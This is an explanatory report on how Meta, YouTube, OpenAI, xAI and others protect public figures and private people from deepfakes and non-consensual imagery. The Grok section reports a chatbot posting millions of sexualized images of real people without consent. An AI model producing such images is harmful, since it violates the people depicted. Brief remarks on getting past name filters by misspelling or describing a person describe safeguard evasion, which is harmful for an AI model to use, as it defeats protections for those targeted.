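Meta does not generally act on reports from people who say they represent the person in an image, unless the reports come from trusted partners or similar organizations. It says it cannot verify at scale that these people have permission, and that false claims could lead it to remove images that adults had shared willingly. A jealous former partner, for example, could use such reports to take down a model's own photographs. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), its response to the decision, does not quantify this risk.

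The Oversight Board recommended that Meta let users name "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, which could report NCII for them. Meta would then know that the person depicted had chosen the reporter. This would probably not have helped in this case unless the woman had named her friend before closing her account and the connection had remained in place afterwards. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from anyone who recognizes a depicted person who has no account. That would cover her situation, but Meta would again have the problem of verifying reports.

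The Board also wanted standard reporting forms worldwide to include a category for AI-generated sexualized impersonation. Its remaining recommendation was to treat such impersonation of a real person as a signal of non-consent. *Consent at the Centre*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that had submitted evidence, goes further. It calls for a presumption of non-consent for realistic sexualized impersonations of identifiable people, and for human review of every report of such content.

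In 2024 the Oversight Board considered having Meta presume that all intimate imagery is non-consensual unless shown otherwise. It rejected this because Meta would remove too many permitted images and its automated tools could not apply such a rule. The signal the Board proposed in 2026 is far narrower. Neither a woman's own photograph nor a picture of an invented person would trigger it.

Meta responded in September 2026 that it was "assessing feasibility" for all three recommendations, but it also said it did not think the new signal was operationally feasible, which was close to a refusal. It argued that people sometimes willingly share AI-made, nearly nude images, and that hiding these from minors is more proportionate than removing them. But a picture that a woman makes and shares of herself is not an impersonation, so this example counts against the Board's proposal only if reviewers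 would often confuse the two. They might, and Meta would have a stronger case if it published a trial measuring how often this happened.

On connected accounts, Meta repeated that it would need to verify that a reporter was authorized. If the user has already named the reporter's account, most of that verification is done, but someone could still open an account in the woman's name and appoint a friend to report for "her". Meta also pointed to services that let people block copies of an image in advance.

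Meta has been slow to act on the earlier decision as well. In *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), Meta promised to replace the dated word "photoshop" in its rule on sexualized fakes. The Board was still asking for the change in June 2026, and the word has since been removed from the policy. Meta made a more important change in October 2025, when it added AI-generated images to its definition of non-consensual intimate imagery, but it still does not count AI generation as a sign of non-consent.

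The definition has also narrowed in one respect. The 2024 text covered imagery that was non-commercial *or* produced in a private setting, while the current text requires both. An AI generator does not produce a picture in any setting, so if reviewers go by what the picture shows, a fake of a woman in her underwear on a public street may fall outside the definition. The Board had asked Meta to drop this condition for AI-made images.

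The two decisions can't show how often each outcome occurs, because they cover only three posts and the Board picks cases for the issues they raise. Fame does not guarantee removal. The user who reported the fake of the Indian woman had seen other explicit AI images of celebrities on Instagram.

### How YouTube searches for a face

A platform could depend much less on reports if it searched for people's faces. In the 2026 case, the Oversight Board considered an opt-in system of this kind for Meta but rejected it because facial recognition raises serious concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias. YouTube has built such a system, called likeness detection.

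According to YouTube, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel to enroll. They submit a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. YouTube then makes a template of the face and checks each new video against the templates of everyone enrolled. It has to scan other people's faces in the videos too, including children's, but says it discards that data immediately and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

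When the system finds a possible match, it adds the video to a list for the enrolled person to review. They can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or leave the video up. YouTube does not grant every request, and it considers whether a video is parody or satire. Some matches are real footage, which the privacy rules don't cover.

YouTube began developing the tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a large talent agency, and tested it with well-known creators. The table follows the chronology in Rijo (2026), *Likeness detection*, except for the last row, which is from Diab (2026), *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

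| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | YouTube names its first test creators, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee |
| October 2025 | First creators in the Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of government officials, candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Talent and management agencies, and the entertainers they represent |
| May 2026 | Adults generally, though not in every country |
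| December 2026 | Musical artists and their representatives, for a new tool that detects singing voices |

Early access to YouTube's likeness detection gave famous creators a search for fakes of themselves, not an exclusive right to removal. Creators could already ask for the removal of faked faces and voices through the privacy process, as YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif pointed out in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). "What this new technology does is scale that protection," he said. People without early access could still complain, but they first had to come across the fake or hear about it from someone else.

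Even with equal access, people with staff find the tool easier to use. A channel's managers and editors can review matches and file requests for the person enrolled, and YouTube accepts them as authorized representatives without further checks. A creator with a team can therefore delegate the whole job, including watching the fakes, which a private person usually has to do herself.

The tool has also become more powerful. Since August 2026 a likeness claim can block a video completely, as Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, explains. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds:

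- the person consented
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- nobody altered the content or made it with AI
- the person does not appear in it

These grounds matter most when the person enrolled is powerful, because a politician who can find AI videos of himself can also try to remove mockery. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube promises to preserve parody and satire of world leaders. But Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that YouTube would not say who was in its pilot group, even when a reporter asked about President Trump. Without the names, or figures on what officials ask YouTube to remove, outsiders can't check how well it keeps the promise.

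### Voices and children

Likeness detection began with faces only. YouTube said in 2026 that it was working on audio, and that September *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described voice as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. If the system uses voice only to confirm a face match, it will miss a cloned voice played over an unrelated still image. The singing tool launched in December does search for voices, but only those of participating artists. A teacher whose pupils clone her voice could still file a privacy complaint once she knew about the recording.

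Nobody under 18 can enroll in YouTube's likeness detection. If someone uploads a deepfake of a sixteen-year-old girl, YouTube scans her face, finds no match among the enrolled adults and discards the data. There are good reasons not to collect ID and face scans from children, but excluding them means YouTube doesn't search for the likenesses of a group at risk of serious harm from deepfakes. YouTube's other rules and detection systems for protecting children may catch the worst videos, but the girl wouldn't be notified of a less explicit fake.

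### Why are there so few removal requests?

YouTube has called the number of removal requests "very small", according to Sato, a reporter for The Verge. Axios reported in March 2026 that creators had flagged relatively few videos over the past year. Both statements are about requests, so we can't tell from them how many videos YouTube removed.

The most reassuring explanation for the low number of requests is that most matches are harmless. They may be real clips, fan videos or jokes that creators don't mind, and some may even bring them publicity. But the tool may also miss many harmful fakes. The low number of requests doesn't rule this out, because creators can't object to videos that the tool never shows them.

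Some creators may also see harmful videos and not act, because reviewing the list takes time or because they expect YouTube to treat them as parody. People who make sexual fakes may mostly post them on other sites, in which case a low number on YouTube is a poor measure of how common the abuse is.

YouTube's early figures come from a period when most of the tool's users were creators, who appear in many videos and may be used to seeing their faces reused. A private adult would probably get fewer matches but might want a larger share of them removed. The figures therefore don't measure how much ordinary people need the tool. To show that, YouTube would have to publish separate enrollment, match and successful removal request counts for established creators and other adults. A test with planted fakes would give a better estimate of recall, the share of fakes the tool finds.

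### Meta's search for famous faces

Meta also searches for faces, to detect "celebrity-bait" advertisements, which use a famous person's picture to draw people into a scam. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta began a trial with about 50,000 public figures in October 2024. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam, they compare the faces in it with the public figure's profile photographs. If there is a match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement.

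People must sign up for YouTube's tool, but Meta enrolled these public figures itself, notified them and let them opt out. Automatic enrollment protects people who never hear of the tool or don't get around to signing up. Meta's list later grew to nearly 500,000 public figures, according to an update to the company's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). Meta has also extended face matching to accounts that impersonate public figures in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

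Meta reports that, in testing, expanding face matching more than doubled the volume of celebrity-bait advertisements that it detected and removed. It also reports that user complaints about such advertisements, as a share of all advertisements shown, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. The first figure is better evidence for face matching, although it doesn't measure how many scams still got through. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret because Meta had introduced several other measures against these scams and people don't report fakes that fool them.

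Limiting this search to public figures is defensible. Scammers use famous faces because people trust them, so a list of celebrities covers many of the faces scammers are likely to use. The search also protects ordinary people who would otherwise lose money to these scams. But it does not protect a private woman who appears in a sexual deepfake, because her face is not on the list and her abuser is not buying advertisements.

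Meta does scan ordinary users' faces for other purposes. In July 2026 it announced a free "Facebook Verified" badge that includes a facial-recognition check, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Free Anti-Fraud Badge* (2026). The check helps show that an account belongs to a real person, but it does not search for fakes of that person.

### Matching services open to anyone

Private people can use hash matching, the technique behind Meta's banks. Meta supported the development of StopNCII.org, where adults can create hashes of intimate images of themselves, whether real or AI-made. Participating platforms then look for copies. Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, offers a similar service for young people, the age group that YouTube's likeness detection leaves out.

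These services don't depend on fame or news coverage, and one hash can spare a victim from reporting every copy. A person who knows that somebody has a particular image can use them before anyone posts it. But they can only find copies of an image that the victim already has. If an abuser generates a new fake from the same holiday photograph, the new image has a different hash. The Oversight Board noted that this makes hash banks less useful against AI-made images, which are easy to produce. A face search can find a fake that nobody has reported, but on Meta's platforms that kind of search still covers only public figures.

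### Was early access a trial or a lasting privilege?

YouTube seems to have given famous people early access to its tool for protecting adults' faces mainly as a trial. In March 2026 it said it planned to expand access significantly over the coming months, and two months later it opened the tool to adults generally. YouTube counts virtually any eligible user as a creator, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026). Starting with well-known creators was also practical because they appear in many videos and are likely targets for impersonation, so they could find faults in the system quickly.

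The delay has a lasting effect because YouTube scans each video only once, at upload. A creator who enrolled in October 2025 had seven more months of uploads checked for their likeness than an adult who had to wait until May 2026. If someone uploaded a fake of that adult in January 2026, the tool will not find it. YouTube could remove most of this difference by scanning older videos for people who enroll late, though that would require far more computing.

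Celebrities may also keep a lead if YouTube continues to offer each new feature to them first. Its search for faces started with a talent agency's clients and top creators, and its search for singing voices has started with artists and their representatives. The limited release of the voice search may be another short trial. Meta's face matching looks more like a lasting protection tier, since two years after launch its list has grown about tenfold but still consists of public figures.

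## What do AI tools block for public figures and for everyone else?

A company can block its AI generator from making a fake, which would spare the target from having to find it on Instagram or YouTube later. How easily the company can do this for a particular person depends on what the user has to give the generator. A film star's name is often enough, but a user who wants a convincing picture of a schoolteacher normally has to provide a photo of her.

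### Famous names and uploaded faces

An AI company can block a picture of a famous person before or after the model generates it. Beforehand, a name filter can compare the request with a list of protected people. This takes little compute, but a user can get past a simple filter by misspelling the name or describing the person, as in "the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad*". A language model can catch many of these descriptions by identifying the person they fit. Afterwards, a recognition check can compare the face in the picture with reference photographs. This works however the user phrased the request, but it will sometimes block a picture of someone who merely looks like a celebrity.

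Both methods need a list of people to protect. The company can draw up the list itself or offer an opt-out, which allows depictions of a person until that person objects. An opt-in rule forbids depictions of a person until that person agrees.

Face matching and name filters do little to protect the schoolteacher. The company has no reference photograph of her, and a user who uploads her picture and types "put her on a beach" doesn't mention her name. Blocking her name would mostly stop harmless requests about other people who share it.

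Uploading a photo of someone's face takes no skill. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison gave ChatGPT a selfie and asked it to add a bear. He described the person in the result as "very clearly me". A stranger could have uploaded the same file with the same request, and neither the file nor the request would have shown whether Willison had agreed.

When users upload photographs of real people, a company can choose among four kinds of rule. It can refuse to edit the photographs, which would prevent a lot of abuse but also rule out birthday cards and family portraits. It can allow edits but block certain results, such as nudity. It can require the uploader to declare that everyone in the photograph has agreed. Or it can ask those people directly, which is the most reliable way to establish consent but impractical for a picture of sixty wedding guests.

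A block on nudity applies regardless of who is in the picture, so in principle it protects a schoolteacher as well as a film star. But it can't catch a picture whose harm is apparent only to people who know the subjects. For example, a fake image of a married colleague in a hotel lobby on another man's arm could suggest an affair, but the block wouldn't stop it because both people are dressed.

Fine-tuning can also make a private person as easy to depict as a celebrity. Someone can tune an open model on photographs of a classmate so that typing a made-up word produces her likeness. No list of famous names contains that word, and if the model runs on the abuser's own computer, the company that released it never sees the request.

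### From a ban to an opt-out list

OpenAI is a useful case because it has tried a ban, an opt-out and an opt-in. It used technical measures to try to stop its DALL·E image generators from producing any picture of a public figure. It dropped this ban for adult public figures in March 2025, when it released 4o image generation in ChatGPT.

Public figures then got the same safeguards as people in uploaded photographs. OpenAI tried to block erotic, hateful and some violent pictures of them, and any photorealistic picture of a public figure under 18. Public figures could also opt out of appearing at all. OpenAI argued that the change would allow useful pictures in education, history, satire and political speech.

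OpenAI's head of model behavior defended the policy more fully in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She argued that broad bans always feel safest, but that companies rarely count the jokes and ideas a ban prevents, because nobody sees them. She wanted the rules on public figures to apply "fairly and equally to everyone, regardless of their 'status'". OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it created a list that would let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves whether to allow it.

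The new policy did remove one inequality. DALL·E had given public figures a blanket protection that nobody else had, so users could not make even a friendly cartoon of a president. With the list, OpenAI also no longer had to define a public figure, at least in theory.

OpenAI was more cautious about artists' styles. In the same release, the model refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, without the artist having to ask. Living painters whose faces the model could reproduce still had to ask OpenAI to block pictures of them.

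### Who could use the opt-out list?

Jang's offer was open to anyone the model could depict, but people could not easily tell whether that included them. OpenAI said only that 4o could draw public figures from a text prompt "in many instances". A regional newsreader, for example, would have had to prompt the model with her own name to find out, and repeat the test with each new model because a later one might be able to depict her.

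The opt-out list was almost useless to private people. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures. To honor such an opt-out, OpenAI would have to search uploaded photographs for the person's face, as YouTube does with videos. Doing this in a chatbot raises reasonable privacy objections, because people upload pictures they don't intend to publish.

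Jang's position is defensible if the opt-out list only covers names. People the model can draw by name can opt out, and the rest don't need to, because typing their names produces a picture of someone else. OpenAI did not explain, in Jang's comments or the system card, whether it also blocked uploaded photographs of people on the list. If it did, celebrities had a protection against uploads that private people could not get.

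People also had to know about the list. At launch, neither Jang's post nor the system card included instructions for joining it. Willison wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures". A few weeks later UTS (2025), an Australian university, published a comment that the country's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. This was one commentator's impression, but if politicians, who have press offices, had missed the list, local councillors probably had too.

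By July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered a form to "public figures", a narrower group than Jang's "anyone who can be depicted". OpenAI therefore still had to decide who counted as a public figure, or else accept everyone who filled in the form.

As with YouTube's likeness detection, people with staff could delegate the work. Here, that meant filing the request and testing whether the block worked. Testing mattered because nobody on the list could see what other users produced in their own chats.

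The opt-out list also gives some people too much power over their image. Jang wanted to leave room for satire, yet an opt-out lets a head of government block every generated picture of themselves, including cartoons. OpenAI described no exception for satire or the public interest. YouTube, by contrast, considers parody when a politician asks it to remove a video. An opt-out limited to realistic pictures would have fitted Jang's argument better.

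### Consent for uploads

OpenAI's written rule for uploaded photographs was stricter than its rule for famous names. Under the July 2025 page, users could not edit an image of "any real individual" without that person's explicit consent. On paper, this opt-in rule gave the schoolteacher stronger protection than the opt-out rule gave a senator whom the model could draw by name.

OpenAI could enforce the rule protecting the senator more easily than the one protecting the teacher, because it could check requests against a list. A user who uploaded the teacher's photograph without her consent broke the rule, but ChatGPT could not distinguish that user from one she had asked for a flattering portrait. The filters on sexual and violent content still applied, though only testing can show how well they work.

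When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it did not allow any edits to uploaded photographs of realistic children, regardless of who the child was or whether anyone had consented. Its software classified each upload as showing no realistic person, an adult or a child. The software was supposed to label a photograph "child" if it showed both an adult and a child, and OpenAI tuned it to do the same in borderline cases. It recognized 97% of the children in OpenAI's own test.

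Because of this caution, some young-looking adults could not edit their own pictures, and a parent could not add a party hat to a photo of a toddler. But it gave an unknown child about as much protection as a child actor. A company can therefore protect private people in uploaded photos without identifying them, if it is willing to refuse many harmless requests.

### Bryan Cranston and the opt-in rule in Sora 2

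OpenAI again blocked public figures by default in Sora 2, a video generator it launched with a social app on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company set stricter policies than it had for still images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

A public figure could appear only by joining a consent feature called cameo, which OpenAI later renamed characters. Anyone who joined let the app capture their face and voice, chose who could use them and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included their character, including other users' unpublished drafts. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that after the boxer and influencer Jake Paul joined, users showed him facing the police over a fake hit-and-run and causing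 a scene on an airplane.

OpenAI's Sora generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On October 20, he, the union, OpenAI and talent agencies published a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress on unauthorized digital replicas.

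Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced the opt-in policy after these complaints. But according to the joint statement, OpenAI had required opt-in from the start and the videos of Cranston were unintentional. OpenAI's launch document supports the statement, at least for public figures, so Cranston's problem was mainly one of enforcement. Two large agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had already opted their clients out of Sora 2 earlier in October. Opting out should be unnecessary in an opt-in system, so the agencies evidently did not trust the default.

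The promise in the joint statement covers "all artists, performers, and individuals", so it formally gives a schoolteacher the same protection as Cranston. But the safeguards that OpenAI strengthened were meant to stop Sora from reproducing people who had not opted in, and software can block a likeness far more easily when it can recognize the face and voice. Actors therefore probably gained the most from the change. The statement contains no details of what OpenAI changed and no count of the unauthorized videos that still got through.

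Cranston also had help that few people have. His union and his agency negotiated with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, contributed a quotation to the statement. Even so, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. An individual without a union's professional staff could not do so either.

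### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

The opt-in rule did not stop users from depicting dead celebrities. Sora users made videos of the television presenter Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams. They also made videos that altered Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech. One showed him making monkey noises during the speech, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes*.

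King's estate complained, and in mid-October, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused all depictions of him. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness. Representatives and estates could now ask OpenAI to exclude a person. OpenAI's rules thus allowed Sora to depict living public figures only if they had opted in, but dead ones unless someone had opted out on their behalf.

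Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, Bernice King, did not accept that free speech was at stake in many of the videos, which she called "foolishness". She also noted that her father had never been an elected official. Her claim is narrower than OpenAI's and perhaps better. The case for letting people mock the powerful is strongest when the target holds or has held office, and it hardly applies to a video of a murdered clergyman making animal noises. But blocking every depiction of him also stops a history teacher from making a respectful one.

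Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who was a public or historical figure, or whether each family would have to ask separately. Zelda Williams, Robin Williams's daughter, had meanwhile resorted to asking fans to stop sending her such videos. The King estate had an institution behind it and a name that made it very damaging for OpenAI to refuse. Most bereaved families have neither, and a user who has a photograph of their relative can still make a video, even though typing the relative's name would not work.

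### Different proof of consent

By March 2026, OpenAI had begun letting Sora users turn photographs of family and friends into video if they formally declared that the people shown had agreed. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI still promised to block depictions of public figures, except those who used the characters feature.

OpenAI now required a public figure's own consent, but accepted an uploader's word that a private person had consented. A private person could also create a character of themselves and control how others used it. But OpenAI described no check that would stop someone else from uploading a photograph of that person and falsely claiming to have their consent, and it didn't say it would notify the person shown.

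OpenAI partly made up for the weaker proof of consent for videos made from uploaded photographs by limiting their content more tightly. It said the safeguards were even stricter than those for characters, and stricter again if the photograph showed a child or a young-looking person. Sora also put a watermark on these videos when users shared them. The tighter limits were sensible, because a company that is less sure of consent should allow less. Someone could still make a video of a private person without her permission if it broke none of the content rules. It could show her apparently drunk at work, for example, if the filters did not treat that as harassment.

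A day after OpenAI published these rules, it announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the decision to the demand for computing power and a shift toward business customers, and mentions no problem with likenesses. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on April 26, and developer access was scheduled to end on September 24. Closing the app ended a system in which people recorded their own consent and could see how others used their likenesses.

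### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

ChatGPT still generates images, and since November it has also made short GIF animations. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion images a week across the company's products. If one in 10,000 showed a person edited without their consent (a hypothetical rate), that would be 400,000 images a week. No company could ask that many people for permission, let alone everyone in the other images.

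OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, bar users from using the company's "Visual Capabilities" to reproduce any person's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights". The terms define these capabilities as the models' ability to accept images and videos as input. Read literally, the rule applies when a user uploads a photograph of anyone, but not when a user asks the model to draw a senator by name.

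OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, cover both routes with a weaker rule, which forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic picture of the senator taking a bribe would break this rule, but an obvious cartoon of him probably would not. The policies also ban harassment, defamation, impersonation and non-consensual intimate content, in the same words for everyone.

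The written rules therefore still protect the private person at least as much as the public figure, and more in the typical case. The service terms require the schoolteacher's express consent before a user turns her photograph into a cartoon, while only the weaker rule applies if the model draws the senator without a photograph from the user. This difference is easy to justify, since people have good reasons to draw politicians even when the politicians object.

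Neither document explains how a user should prove consent. The strict wording may mainly serve to make the user responsible, so that OpenAI can suspend an account after a complaint. Ordinary users probably break the rule often, because many who upload a group photograph will not have asked everyone in it. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what the software will refuse. OpenAI has said that political, sexual and other sensitive deepfakes of real people violate its policies and that its filters check for them, but it doesn't publish separate results for famous and private people.

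Neither document mentions the opt-out form from 2025, so it is unclear whether public figures can still use it. Private people may have a better option under some privacy laws, including the European Union's, which let a person ask OpenAI to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that the company weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, which should generally favor a private person over a politician. But the procedure covers what ChatGPT reveals about someone, and it would not obviously stop a user who already has that person's photograph from using it.

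The table compares OpenAI's rules for four of its tools.

| Tool and date of rules | Public figures | Private people | Proof of consent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, 2025 | Adults allowed by name unless they opted out | No edits to a real person's image without explicit consent | None specified | Opt-out form for public figures; reports from anyone |
| Sora 2, March 2026 (app since closed) | Blocked unless they enrolled | Uploads allowed with consent, under stricter content limits | Own enrollment for characters; uploader's declaration for photographs | Withdraw or delete a character's videos; report others |
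| ChatGPT image tools, November 2026 | No use without consent that could confuse authenticity | Same, plus express consent for uploaded photographs | None specified | Report misuse |
| Prompt-to-Voice, November 2026 | No copying of a voice without express consent | Same | None specified | Report misuse |

The third column's stricter upload rules also protect a public figure if the user uploads a photograph instead of typing a name.

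Reporting is the remedy all four tools share. Sora had a public feed where a friend might notice a fake, but a picture made in ChatGPT first appears only to the user who requested it. The person shown may not learn of it until classmates or colleagues already have copies. A critique of Sora in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* similarly argues that controls inside an app are insufficient when ordinary people have no scalable way to detect misuse across the open web.

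OpenAI's rules also apply only to its own products. Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney set their own rules for their image and video generators, and those rules may differ from OpenAI's. A person who gets one company to block their likeness has to ask each of the others separately.

### Blocked voices

Voice cloning changes the balance between public figures and everyone else because users usually upload a recording of the voice they want to copy, even if the person is famous. A short recording can be enough. A politician's speeches are easy to find, but so is the voice of anyone who posts videos or has recorded a voicemail greeting.

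A company can protect selected people with a blocked-voice list. Software converts a recording of each listed person into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes their voice. When a user submits a sample, the software compares it with the stored voiceprints and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. Catching poor recordings of a president requires a strict setting, which also blocks some people who happen to sound like him.

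ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, introduced a list of "no-go voices" in 2024, starting with candidates in American and British national elections. In March of that year, OpenAI previewed a cloning model called Voice Engine and recommended that any wide release of such technology include a similar list of prominent figures and a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice.

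The second safeguard is the one that matters to private people. A service can ask the speaker to read out a sentence it has just chosen, which somebody with only an old recording can't easily do. This protects both a schoolteacher and a prime minister without the company needing to know who they are. It also shuts out some people with a good reason to use old recordings, such as patients who have lost the ability to speak, so a company would need another way to verify them.

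A service that reliably verified every speaker would have little need for a list of famous voices. The list is a useful backup when verification fails, and it takes little effort to build because a few hundred voiceprints may cover the candidates in an election. If a company has only the list, everyone else's protection depends on the honesty of whoever has a recording of their voice.

OpenAI's newer Prompt-to-Voice tool creates a voice from a written description, without a recording. Its terms forbid customers to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Private people are probably safer from misuse of this tool than celebrities are, because a user might get close to a famous actor's voice by describing it, but a description is unlikely to reproduce a private person's voice well enough to fool their family.

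## How well do AI safeguards hold for ordinary people?

OpenAI's written rules protect private people at least as well as public figures, but the rules help only if the software enforces them. The largest known failure of such safeguards involved another company's chatbot, Grok, which is built into the social network X. Over about 11 days around New Year 2026, Grok publicly posted roughly two to three million sexualized images, many of them altered photographs of real people who had not consented.

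### How the Grok episode unfolded

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made Grok and also owned X. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" that allowed nudity on Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits platforms. In December all users gained access to Grok's image generation and editing features, according to a lawsuit covered in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

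With most AI tools, an abuser has to find a photograph, upload it and then share the result. On X, a user only had to reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would publish the altered picture where her followers could see it. The Nightly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* describes a 31-year-old woman who saw such requests under a picture she had posted. She ignored them because she assumed the chatbot would refuse, but nearly naked images of her were soon circulating on X.

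Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before, according to a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also announced blocks on generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

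The first step reduced the number of images, but it did not protect a woman whose picture a subscriber wanted to alter. AI Forensics found that about half of the images it sampled from late December showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and that this share had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. Most of the drop came before X announced the second step, so the company had probably tightened its filters earlier. Paying users may also have requested different kinds of images.

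Conger and colleagues reported that after the restrictions, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Because those images are not public, nobody outside the company can count them, as outsiders could with the images on X.

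### Regulators and lawsuits

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, followed on January 12, and the European Commission on January 26. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, though Malaysia lifted its block after X announced the new restrictions. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating non-consensual explicit images.

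The investigations have moved much more slowly since then. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, including non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had made no finding against X at that point. The European Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

The European case partly concerns whether X should have foreseen the problem. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. She argues that X should have, because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three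 people for most of 2025.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia alleges that they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, which counts against the suggestion that misuse took ingenuity. This doesn't prove Virginia's claim that the companies deliberately chose weak safeguards, which the courts have yet to decide.

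Since December 2, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools designed for this purpose. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, it also covers systems that lack reasonable and effective safeguards when such images are a foreseeable result. It protects people whether or not they are famous, but it is too new for anyone to know how well regulators will enforce it.

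### Who was in the images?

Three independent counts used AI models to classify pictures in large samples of what Grok posted. Bouchaud (2026) carried out the first, *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each published theirs on January 22.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Main result | Apparent minors | Public figures |
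|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 2% of all images, most not sexualized | 6% of all images |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1–7 | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women | No figure | Some, no figure |
| CCDH | Dec 29–Jan 8 | 20,000 | 65% were sexualized | 0.5% were sexualized images of children | Some, no figure |

Only Bouchaud's count gives a share for public figures. The 6% is a share of all the images, including harmless jokes about footballers, not just the sexualized ones. In a sample of 20,000, that is about 1,200 images, while the 53% showing people in minimal attire is about 10,600. Even if every image of a public figure had shown them in minimal attire, public figures would account for only about 11% of such images.

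The real share was probably lower, because the six people Grok depicted most often were all men (Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers), while 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. But Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to recognize public figures, and it may have missed some, such as a regional politician or a minor actress. If it missed half of them, the upper limit would be about 23%. Even then, the model couldn't have been expected to know most of the people in minimal attire. Some of those were minor influencers, and a few may have been invented.

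Each public figure can face a high risk even if public figures appear in only a small share of the images. Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in about 1,200 of the 20,000 randomly sampled images, or roughly three images each. So many private people use X that very few of them can have appeared that often in the sample. As in the invented example of residual harm, public figures could face the highest individual risk even if most victims were private people.

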